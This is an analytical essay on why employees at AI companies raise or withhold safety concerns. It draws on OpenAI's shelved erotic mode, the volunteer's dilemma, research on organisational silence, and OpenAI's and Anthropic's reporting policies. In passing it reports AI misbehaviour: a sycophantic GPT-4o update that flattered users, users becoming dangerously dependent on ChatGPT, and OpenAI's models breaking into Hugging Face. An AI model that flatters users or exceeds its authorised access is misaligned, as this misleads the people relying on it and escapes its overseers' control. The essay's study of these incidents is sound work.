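In January 2026, OpenAI briefed its council of wellbeing advisors on its plan for an erotic mode in ChatGPT. All the members objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. They expected some users to become unhealthily dependent and minors to get around the age checks. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned against creating a "sexy suicide coach". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* notes that OpenAI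 continued with the plan.

The worry about minors was well founded. At one point the age-checking system misclassified them as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had some 100 million underage users a week, so a similar error rate across all of them would have misclassified about 12 million.

Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, had also told colleagues that she opposed the plan. OpenAI dismissed her in January. According to Futurism, the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She calls the accusation "absolutely false". The public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

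In March OpenAI shelved the adult mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had delayed the feature twice and faced opposition from staff, investors and advisors. The company wanted to wait for long-term research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

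The advisers got what they wanted, but it is hard to know how much credit they deserve. They objected in January, but OpenAI stopped only after investors and employees had objected too, and while the age checks were still a problem. That same week, it also closed its video app Sora and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. The company may simply have been cutting back on troublesome products.

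### Which failures could staff have repaired?

The cases suggest four ways for a review to fail, and employees who speak up have a better chance against some than others.

| Failure | What happened | Could speaking up have repaired it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outweighed concern | OpenAI's managers heard the testers' doubts about GPT-4o and trusted the user metrics | Perhaps, with more specific evidence |
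| Harmful standard | Meta's approvers classed romantic conversations with children as acceptable | Only if the approvers had overlooked the passage |
| Missing facts | Microsoft's first reviewers lacked the relevant records or didn't look for them | Yes, if someone who knew about the surveillance had told them |
| Advice without authority | OpenAI kept building the adult mode after its council objected | It probably helped, alongside pressure from investors |

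Speaking up works best when reviewers are missing a fact. The companion chatbot's reviewers think its users are adults, and an engineer who has read the logs could correct them in one sentence. At Microsoft, the decisive fact would have been known to someone who worked closely with the Israeli account. But it may not have been known to anyone, since staff can't tell from a large storage bill what a customer is storing.

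The GPT-4o case is harder to judge. A tester who says a model "feels off" gives a manager little evidence to weigh against the ratings of thousands of users. Twenty conversations in which the model praised terrible business plans would have been much harder to dismiss. But if the employees who spoke to the Times are right, the team had already identified sycophancy and was discussing it. In that case, the testers needed a rule that allowed their judgment to delay a launch, which is roughly what OpenAI promised afterwards.

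When a company's standard is itself harmful, the company may already know everything the employee knows. Suppose the chatbot company had written down that emotional dependence is acceptable in users over 13. The engineer could tell the reviewers about the teenagers, and they would still approve the product under that standard. Meta's senior safety staff did object in writing to closely related plans, and the company's head of global policy shared their unease. A more outspoken colleague would probably have added little inside the company. A news agency achieved more in a few weeks by asking questions, at least on the passages about children.

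Advisers without authority face a similar problem, but they can gather allies. Unanimous opposition from a council of eight didn't stop the adult mode on its own, but it is harder for an executive to ignore specialists, employees and investors together.

### Would better tests have been enough?

A simpler explanation, at least for GPT-4o, is that OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy. Anthropic had built one in 2022, and OpenAI was still developing its own when it released the update. If that test had been ready, HH might have failed it, and nobody would have needed to argue about a feeling. OpenAI drew much the same conclusion, and in 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor test results.

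This is a strong argument, but a test only helps if the company will act on the result. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception in 2025, and it used them more to track progress than to block launches. After the HH episode, it restored the March version to keep the gains in mathematics and coding, even though it knew that version was too sycophantic. That may have been the best choice available over a hurried weekend, but it suggests that good scores elsewhere could have outweighed a bad sycophancy score, much as they outweighed the testers' opinion.

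Reviews can also miss a harm because nobody has thought to test for it. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but weren't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. The early signs came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received strange emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Testers who dislike something they can't yet measure are useful for the same reason, because their unease can lead to a new test.

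Better tests would have done little to prevent the failures at Meta and Microsoft. Meta's testers would have measured chatbots against a standard that permitted the harm. Microsoft's problem was a customer's conduct, and the company needed to ask better questions about its own records. For the adult mode, OpenAI did have a useful measurement, the age check's 12% error rate, which may well have contributed to the decision to stop. But a perfect age check would have answered only the objection about minors, and the council was also worried about adults.

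So better tests might have been enough for GPT-4o, but probably not for the other three. Four cases can't show how common each failure is, and these four aren't a representative sample. They became public because testers spoke up, safety staff put their objections in emails that a court could later obtain, or sources talked to reporters. If the engineers at the chatbot company say nothing about the teenagers, a court will have no email to find, and the review will look like a success.

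## Why employees keep quiet

An engineer at the chatbot company could tell the reviewers about the teenagers in one sentence. Before she does, she will probably consider her chance of changing the outcome (p), the value she places on preventing the harm (b), and what she might lose by speaking (c). She has reason to speak if p × b is greater than c.

Suppose an employee would pay $50,000 to keep a warmer chatbot away from teenagers, and expects to lose $10,000 in bonuses if she speaks up. She should speak if she thinks her chance of success is better than one in five. Her managers can silence her by punishing people who speak, which raises her expected loss, or just by ignoring them, which lowers her chance of success. Even a decent person may also put too low a value on preventing the harm, because most of it would fall on strangers, while she alone would lose the bonuses.

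### The volunteer's dilemma

Several engineers have read the logs, so each can hope that a colleague will speak up and face the consequences instead. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models this kind of situation as a game and links it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described among bystanders at emergencies.

In the game, N people know about a problem. If at least one of them speaks up, all N gain b, including those who stayed silent. Everyone who speaks up loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody speaks up, nobody gains anything.

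Someone who is the only person to know will speak, because b is greater than c. If others know too, her best choice depends on them. She would rather keep quiet if somebody else is going to speak, and rather speak if nobody is. In the game's symmetric mixed equilibrium, everyone keeps quiet with the same probability, q, and nobody could do better by changing it. For this to hold, speaking and keeping quiet must have the same expected payoff:

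b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1))

The left side is the payoff from speaking, and the right side is the payoff from silence, which is b times the chance that at least one of the other N − 1 people speaks. So q^(N−1) = c/b, and each person keeps quiet with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N keep quiet is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

With the engineer's figures, c/b is 0.2:

| People who know | Chance that each one speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
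|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody speaks approaches 20%. The teenagers would be safest if only one engineer knew about them. Waiting for each other doesn't help the engineers either, because each ends up with b − c on average, the same as if she had spoken.

In the game, speaking always works. If speaking works only half the time, the expected benefit halves, the ratio rises to 0.4, and ten engineers all keep quiet 36% of the time. If it works less than one time in five, none of them has reason to speak.

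The game also treats everyone as identical. In a real team, one engineer may have savings and a senior job while another needs a work visa, and the rest may leave speaking up to the first. Diekmann (1993) points out that the game has other equilibria, in which one particular person speaks and everybody else relies on her, but people usually can't reach these without coordination. A company could coordinate its employees by making a named engineer responsible for reporting who uses the product.

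One employee's objection also isn't always enough. Meta's safety staff objected in writing, and the company went ahead anyway. If an objection needs several supporters, the engineers can't rely on a single colleague to make it, and each new supporter may make speaking less dangerous for the others. Colleagues can also agree on who will speak, whereas the players in the game decide separately. Some people would speak out of duty whatever the odds.

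The formula predicts that larger groups will fail more often, but laboratory experiments have generally not found this. It therefore forecasts poorly, but it does explain how ten people who all want a problem fixed could leave it alone.

### Fear and futility

In 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken of New York University proposed a model of organisational silence in which employees see what happens to colleagues who speak up, discuss it, and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, an article on this research, cites an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

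Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people with full-time jobs in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Eight had kept quiet about a question of ethics or fairness.

Twelve of the 40 said they feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 11 feared damaging a relationship, and 10 thought speaking would make no difference. Nine feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion. People worry about labels because labels affect their later work. Once colleagues think of someone as a troublemaker, they may hear her ordinary questions as attacks and stop inviting her to meetings. She finds it harder to get help and information, and her work suffers, which makes the label look accurate.

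In 26 of the 34 cases, the interviewee believed that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up", said a woman at an internet consulting firm. Her colleagues thought speaking up would achieve nothing, and many of them quit. Their silence resembled the volunteer's dilemma, except that they weren't waiting for someone else to speak up.

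Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to speak up with an expected-utility calculation, like the one at the start of this section, but add that the calculation leaves out emotion. A frightened person more easily remembers the times when speaking up went badly, and so may overestimate the danger.

The interviews are better evidence of why employees keep quiet than of how common silence is. The researchers recruited volunteers from four part-time MBA classes, offering a chance to win a restaurant voucher, and said the study was about when people speak to their superiors, so people with a story about keeping quiet may have been more likely to volunteer. Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan later studied silence using a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers. They found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key part in it, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees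 Often Don't Speak Up*.

### Psychological safety and unspoken rules

Amy Edmondson's 1999 paper on psychological safety shifted attention from the individual to the team. She defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking a naive question. In a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by seeking feedback and discussing errors. The study shows an association, and learning well may also make teams feel safer.

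A safe team may still not be enough. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, carried out four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation and going on to surveys. They found that people follow rules about speaking up that they rarely examine. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog summary, lists five:

- The boss identifies with the current plan and will take criticism of it personally.
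- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up has bad consequences for the person who does it.

An engineer who followed these rules could hardly tell the reviewers about the teenagers. The logs suggest that teenagers use the chatbot but don't prove it, and she has no age check to offer. Her product manager listed the users as "adults" in the plan, so correcting this in a review meeting would mean contradicting the manager in front of the manager's superiors.

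The engineer might not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the study's observation that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". This makes the rules about speaking up hard for a manager to change. If the product manager tells her team they can always come to her, the engineer may believe her and still think it rude to bring half-finished evidence. The reviewers could do more by asking the engineers directly who uses the product, since answering a question breaks fewer rules than volunteering a criticism.

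### What engineers feel able to do

Widder and colleagues asked software engineers what had made it harder or easier to act on their ethical concerns. One replied only, "Money." Others mentioned medical conditions or families to support. The engineers who acted often had something to fall back on. One had received life insurance money after his father's death, and another's parents had promised that he wouldn't end up on the street.

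Visas were another constraint. An interviewee said that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which tie a worker's right to stay in the United States to a job, have to find new work quickly if they lose their jobs, so they take whatever is available. People also feared for their reputations. After one engineer raised a concern in the aid sector, a director told him that his contract protected him from dismissal, but that the sector was small and his career in it was pretty much over.

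Both hostile and pleasant managers discouraged people from speaking up. One respondent found it harder to object because "the boss was a friendly chap". Another said that working remotely had helped because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion.

The size of the concern also mattered. An engineer who found an error in safety simulations for construction cranes got an enthusiastic response and a big investigation, because recent accidents had made everyone nervous. An engineer at a payday lender objected to the whole business and concluded that this was "not really a concern you can raise", since he would in effect be asking the founders to close the company. The chatbot engineers' concern falls between these two. An age check would fix the problem, but losing teenage users might undo the growth the company expects from the product.

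Objecting could also make people ill. One engineer was so distressed by what his employer asked of him that he threw up in the parking lot before work. Another spent weeks in bed with depression after his objection failed. Some of the cost c therefore arises before anyone retaliates, and an employee who has been through this once may be slower to speak the next time.

Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need power more than help spotting problems. Their interviews support this, although only one interviewee worked at a very large technology company at the time. Engineers at leading AI companies may have more colleagues who share their concerns, and more money to lose.

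*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) gives a broader but less detailed picture. In its survey of developers in Silicon Valley and the surrounding Bay Area, most said they would build a feature that restricted people's freedoms, while the rest would refuse or escalate the issue. Among those working in social media or advertising technology, more than half would build it "without significant objection". In the whole sample, 81% thought their chief executive's or founder's personal beliefs influenced the product a great deal or a fair amount, which may help explain why objecting seems futile. But the question about freedoms was hypothetical, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

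### Ethics staff and personal risk

The interviews in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* suggest that objecting is no easier for employees whose job is to raise objections. Ethics staff had no authority of their own, so they had to win over one product team at a time through tact and personal contacts. If an objection went badly, the person who had made it took the blame, which Ali and colleagues call the "individualization of risk".

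A man the researchers call Dave started the AI ethics work at his company. He left because he realised that if a serious problem came up around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. He said companies put this pressure on people who often aren't senior enough to make the decision.

The standard of proof could also be too high to meet. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it. He never saw anyone find any while he was there. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. With each reorganisation, ethics staff can lose allies they spent months winning, and then have to bring bad news to people they don't know.

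Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, felt she had to speak up whenever something terrible seemed to be happening, and to stay diplomatic when colleagues responded with hostility.

The survey by Olson and colleagues suggests otherwise. Of the 123 practitioners who saw ethical problems in their employer's software, 75 felt the company valued their opinions about these problems. Women were more likely than men to feel this way and to share their views with senior colleagues. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to feel valued and to say their views had changed the product.

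This doesn't refute what Ali's interviewees said. The two largest groups in the survey sample were white men from richer countries, mostly in Europe and North America, and Black women from poorer ones, mostly in Africa, so the effects of race and gender can't easily be separated from those of region. The difference may lie in the employers, since Ali's interviewees worked at large technology and consulting firms, where a Black woman may well be more isolated than at a software company in Africa.

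Olson's respondents also give some reason to doubt that speaking up is usually futile. Of the 116 who answered a question about influence, 85 thought that sharing their views with senior colleagues affected the final product at least sometimes, while 31 said it rarely or never did. Those who spoke up more often also reported more influence, perhaps because success encourages people to speak again.

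### Pressures inside AI companies

Employees of frontier AI companies face some additional pressures. Much of their wealth can be in company shares, so exposing a scandal that delays a product may lose them money even if nobody retaliates. Andrew Duca, who runs a tax software company, told IT Brew that developers who earn seven figures will overlook a lot. He also thinks people now worry more about finding another job. Many may also worry about their visas, since around 40% of Silicon Valley's technology workers were born abroad, according to Miklian and Hoelscher.

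Secrecy makes it hard to check whether a worry is justified. An engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't freely describe an unreleased model to a child psychologist and ask what she thinks. Secrecy also makes employees' silence harder to study. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements.

Employees may also fear that the company will identify them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) supports insiders who want to raise concerns. Drawing on public reports, AIWI says that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal communications and find out which employees had access to the leaked information.

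Employees who believe they need solid data before speaking up may run out of time when their company is racing to launch. According to AIWI, insiders said in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. Testers of an earlier model had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the process.

Loyalty to a mission can also keep people quiet without making them feel selfish. Many people join AI companies hoping to make AI safe. An employee who thinks her company is more careful than its rivals may worry that criticism will slow it down and help the others. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it loosened its safety framework in 2026. But the same loyalty can make people speak out if they decide the company has abandoned its purpose, so the overall effect of loyalty on silence is unclear.

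### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that people who refused to sign or broke the terms risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Such terms seem to have been common at OpenAI since 2017.

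Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, left in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He confirmed this on May 11 in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued them at $1.7 million to $2 million. He didn't yet have a particular criticism to make, but wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future".

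On May 17 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Sam Altman announced the next day that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known the agreements contained such a provision. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had known of the provisions and approved them.

OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed its exit agreement. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from the standard agreement and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. In July, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said his company had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since June 1 and wouldn't enforce the old ones. That month, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange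 Commission that OpenAI's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. The public record doesn't show whether the commission acted.

This was close to a volunteer's dilemma. More than 500 people may have signed, by one LessWrong estimate. Any of them could have exposed the terms for everyone's benefit, but whoever did so risked a fortune, and the secrecy clause made it hard for them to coordinate. One person's refusal turned out to be enough to expose the terms. If OpenAI's statement is accurate, the company had never carried out the threat that kept the others quiet.

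Employees were still afraid to speak out after OpenAI withdrew the terms. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Kokotajlo pointed out that former staff were also still bound by ordinary confidentiality agreements. OpenAI has since published a policy on raising concerns, but employees still have to judge whether the company will follow it when a launch is at stake.

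### When silence is sound judgement

Some employees keep quiet because they have nothing to report. In Olson's survey, 88 of the 217 practitioners said their employer's software raised no ethical issues. Others see something worrying but know too little to judge it. The chatbot engineer can see homework questions in the logs, but some may come from teachers, and another team may be about to release an age check she hasn't heard of.

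Thirteen of the 40 people whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed gave reasons for keeping quiet such as their own inexperience or junior rank. One said, "I was new, learning my job". She may have been right to wait. If employees reported every doubt, they would also overwhelm the company's reviewers, who might then miss an important warning.

An employee can also keep quiet because she accepts that her managers made a decision well, even though she disagrees with it. OpenAI's choice to restore the imperfect March version of GPT-4o may have been such a decision. A tester who had already argued against sycophancy could reasonably have said nothing more that weekend.

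But an employee who lacks context can often get it by asking. The chatbot engineer could ask the reviewers whether they know how many users are under 18. If they do, she will learn what they have done about it, and if they don't, they will want to find out. She should be much surer of her facts before leaking to a newspaper, because a mistaken question wastes only a few minutes, while a mistaken leak could expose users' private conversations or ruin a colleague's reputation.

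She should also be a little suspicious of her own modesty, because if she is afraid to speak, she has a motive to decide that she doesn't know enough. Junior staff have less context than their managers but more to fear from them, so "I was new" could be a sound reason for keeping quiet or an excuse. She could ask herself whether she would still keep quiet if her manager could never find out who asked.

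## Reporting channels and protection from retaliation

An anonymous reporting channel would let the engineer ask about the teenagers without her manager finding out who asked. Before using it, she would want to know who reads the reports, what they do with them, and what could happen to her if the company guessed she had sent one.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for reporting safety concerns. OpenAI accepts reports about almost any danger from its technology but doesn't promise to investigate them formally. Anthropic promises to investigate, but only if the report is about a breach of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

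### How OpenAI handles a safety concern

Suppose the chatbot company adopts OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) word for word. Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company can then report two kinds of problem. "Misconduct" means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering people at work. An "AI safety concern" is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The engineer's worry about teenagers is clearly a safety concern, and she doesn't need proof to report it, only a reasonable belief that the company should look at it further.

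OpenAI prefers that employees raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings first, because judging them takes a lot of context. Employees who are uncomfortable doing that, or who have tried it without success, can go to the Compliance team directly or through the Integrity Line, a 24-hour reporting service introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). The line lets employees stay anonymous while Compliance sends them questions, and OpenAI says it has no access to the metadata that would identify them.

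The facts in a report can still identify its author. If only four engineers read the chatbot's usage logs, a report about homework questions in those logs must have come from one of them, and only one of them might be able to answer a follow-up question.

Compliance then consults specialists on the subject. They check whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information, but they don't have to decide for themselves whether the chatbot is safe for teenagers. If the check is satisfactory, Compliance can close the matter. If not, it can take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says the process is "not considered a formal investigation in nature". Compliance tells the engineer when it has finished, but the policy sets no deadline and doesn't entitle her to written reasons.

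This check would work well at the chatbot company, whose reviewers wrongly think that all the users are adults. Compliance would find the mistake, and somebody would have to review the launch again. The check would have done much less about Meta's chatbot standards, because Compliance could have closed the case after finding that the right people had approved them.

OpenAI handles misconduct reports more strictly. It aims to acknowledge them within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to send an update within 30 days. It checks for conflicts of interest before choosing an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews the people involved. Serious allegations may go to the board's Audit Committee. In some types of cases, OpenAI may contact the employee again about a month after closing the investigation to ask about retaliation.

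The engineer's wording therefore affects how her report is handled. If she reports only that nobody has considered teenagers, she gets the informal review. To get an investigator and a deadline, she has to allege an intentional breach of policy, for example that the product manager wrote "adults" on purpose to avoid a stricter review. That would mean accusing her manager of dishonesty, which she can't prove and may not believe. It seems a mistake for the process to treat an accusation against a colleague more seriously than a warning about children.

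### How Anthropic handles a breach of its safety framework

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the first version. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, though research partners and organisations that evaluate its models seem able to use it too. They can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, which runs reporting systems for many employers.

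Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern Kaplan. Kaplan is well placed to handle reports because he knows the framework and has the authority to act on a breach, but many reports would presumably question decisions he helped make. The president is more independent, though still part of management.

This policy would not cover a concern about lonely teenagers, because the Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks. Anthropic told AIWI's researchers and the public that other policies cover other misconduct, but it had not published them as of December 2025.

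The positions reverse if an employee discovers that her company skipped a required test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. Anthropic's channel is meant for such reports. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, so her report would get the informal review unless the company had also broken the law or skipped the test intentionally.

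The narrow scope of Anthropic's reporting channel became more important when the company loosened its framework in February 2026, because with fewer fixed commitments there are fewer breaches to report. An employee might think that Anthropic had accepted far too much risk, but if the officer had followed the procedure, the employee would only have a disagreement, which the channel isn't designed to handle.

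### A regulator that has to answer in writing

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, can file a "differing professional opinion" if they think the agency has taken a wrong position on a technical question. The employee writes down the agency's position, why she disagrees, and what could happen if the agency doesn't change it. A senior manager then appoints a panel of people who didn't take part in the original decision, and the employee can suggest names for one of the seats. The panel meets her, agrees with her on what the issues are, and reports its findings. The manager must then send her a written decision. She can appeal to a more senior official and can ask the agency to publish the file.

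An employee can use the whole procedure and still be overruled. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that newly studied nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He wanted the plant shut down until its operator resolved the question. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. But Peck got reasons that he and other engineers could examine, and the agency couldn't later deny that he had warned it.

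| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it | What the employee gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety concern | Any good-faith worry about harm from its AI | Compliance, with specialists | Notice that the review has ended |
| OpenAI, misconduct | Breaches of law or company policy | An internal investigator | An update within 30 days, and the outcome as far as privacy allows |
| Anthropic | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about him | An investigation |
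| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Technical disagreement with the agency's position | A panel that didn't make the decision | A written decision and a right of appeal |

An AI company couldn't copy the nuclear procedure without changes. A panel can take months, which is too slow for a chatbot launching next week. The file might also contain trade secrets, so the company would rarely agree to publish it. But two colleagues from another division could hear the engineer's concerns in a day, and the executive in charge could write a page explaining why she was launching anyway. If she has to sign a statement acknowledging that many users are fourteen, she may well decide to wait for the age check.

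### A good policy may still go unused

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has published. OpenAI expanded it from three pages to thirteen and, by AIWI's count, at least partly addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. AIWI's praise for the new deadlines is a little generous, since OpenAI sets them only for misconduct.

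AIWI criticizes the policy for giving the engineer no right of appeal, and no direct route to the board's safety committee if Compliance closes her case. It also objects that the policy doesn't explain how independent Compliance is of the executives whose decisions it examines. OpenAI promises to get an employee's consent before revealing her identity, but only in an appendix for the European Union. AIWI also doubts that a court would enforce the ban on retaliation where no law already forbids it, because American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

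Most of OpenAI's competitors disclosed even less. In December 2025, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy, or only fragments of one. AIWI credits Anthropic with publishing its policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That claim is arguable, because California's new whistleblowing law took effect two weeks later.

Employees cannot tell from any of this whether a channel works. AIWI therefore calls publishing a policy the first level of transparency and publishing evidence of its use the second. That evidence would include the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, how often retaliation follows, and whether the people who reported were satisfied. No AI company had reached the second level by December 2025. Anthropic had come closest by committing to monitor its reporting system, with internal and external reviews,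 and by informally sharing some information about the system's use with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks.

Even good figures would need interpreting, because a company that gets no reports may have no problems, or its staff may distrust the channel or have something easier to use. One Anthropic employee wrote that a hypothetical concern about the company's safety framework would in reality go into whichever Slack channel seemed most suitable. If colleagues read such messages and act on them, an unused hotline is not a cause for concern.

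Better evidence comes from other industries. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million internal reports that employees of American public companies had made through NAVEX's reporting systems. Companies whose reporting was one standard deviation higher had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over the next three years.

The finding should reassure an executive who fears that a busy hotline means an unhealthy company. It doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and behave better in other ways. Reports to company hotlines also tend to be about personnel matters such as harassment, so Stubben and Welch's data can't show whether a hotline helps a company discover that its chatbot harms teenagers.

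AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. In 75% of the SEC's successful whistleblower cases in 2021, the person had reported inside the company first. Among people who suffered documented retaliation, 95% had reported internally first.

The second figure is less alarming than it looks. If most people report internally, most victims of retaliation will have done so too. Companies also often don't know about confidential reports to regulators, so they can't easily punish the people who made them. The gap between 75% and 95% still suggests that internal reporting carries extra risk, although the two figures describe different groups of people.

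The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by the legal department, because a company's lawyers have to act in the company's interest. AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern. This advice is sound for someone who suspects that executives are hiding a serious danger, but it is probably too cautious for an engineer who wants the reviewers to know about some homework questions. If every such engineer waited for a lawyer, the company would launch many products without learning facts that its own staff could easily have supplied.

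An employee who isn't sure she has found a problem can use AIWI's Third Opinion service. She and AIWI choose independent experts together, and she asks them her question anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The chatbot engineer could ask a child psychologist, without naming the product, whether a chatbot's warm manner and long memory are likely to make a lonely fourteen-year-old dependent on it.

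### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who had regularly talked to outside experts as part of their jobs. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

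The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said at the time that the three employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to its work (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI told him in a meeting that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He got no details and nothing in writing, and a security guard walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email.

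Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an October 8 letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the work, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the rules as they stood. Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading the text it produces as it works. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before he shared them.

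Wang had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The researchers also deny leaking the information behind a September article in The Information about a technique used in OpenAI's Astra model. They argue they had no motive, because the article undermined their own work with other companies.

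OpenAI said its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the three broke its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which include continuing to work with outside auditors. METR declined to comment.

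Later in October, Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reported that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to Greenblatt. It adds that police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which may help explain the company's concern about leaks. The researchers maintain that they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

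The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. Under OpenAI's policy, misconduct includes using unapproved communication channels, improper access to systems, and unauthorised disclosure to third parties, so the company could have had grounds to act even if no secret leaked. But many people who work on security set messages to disappear out of habit, and once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they contained secrets.

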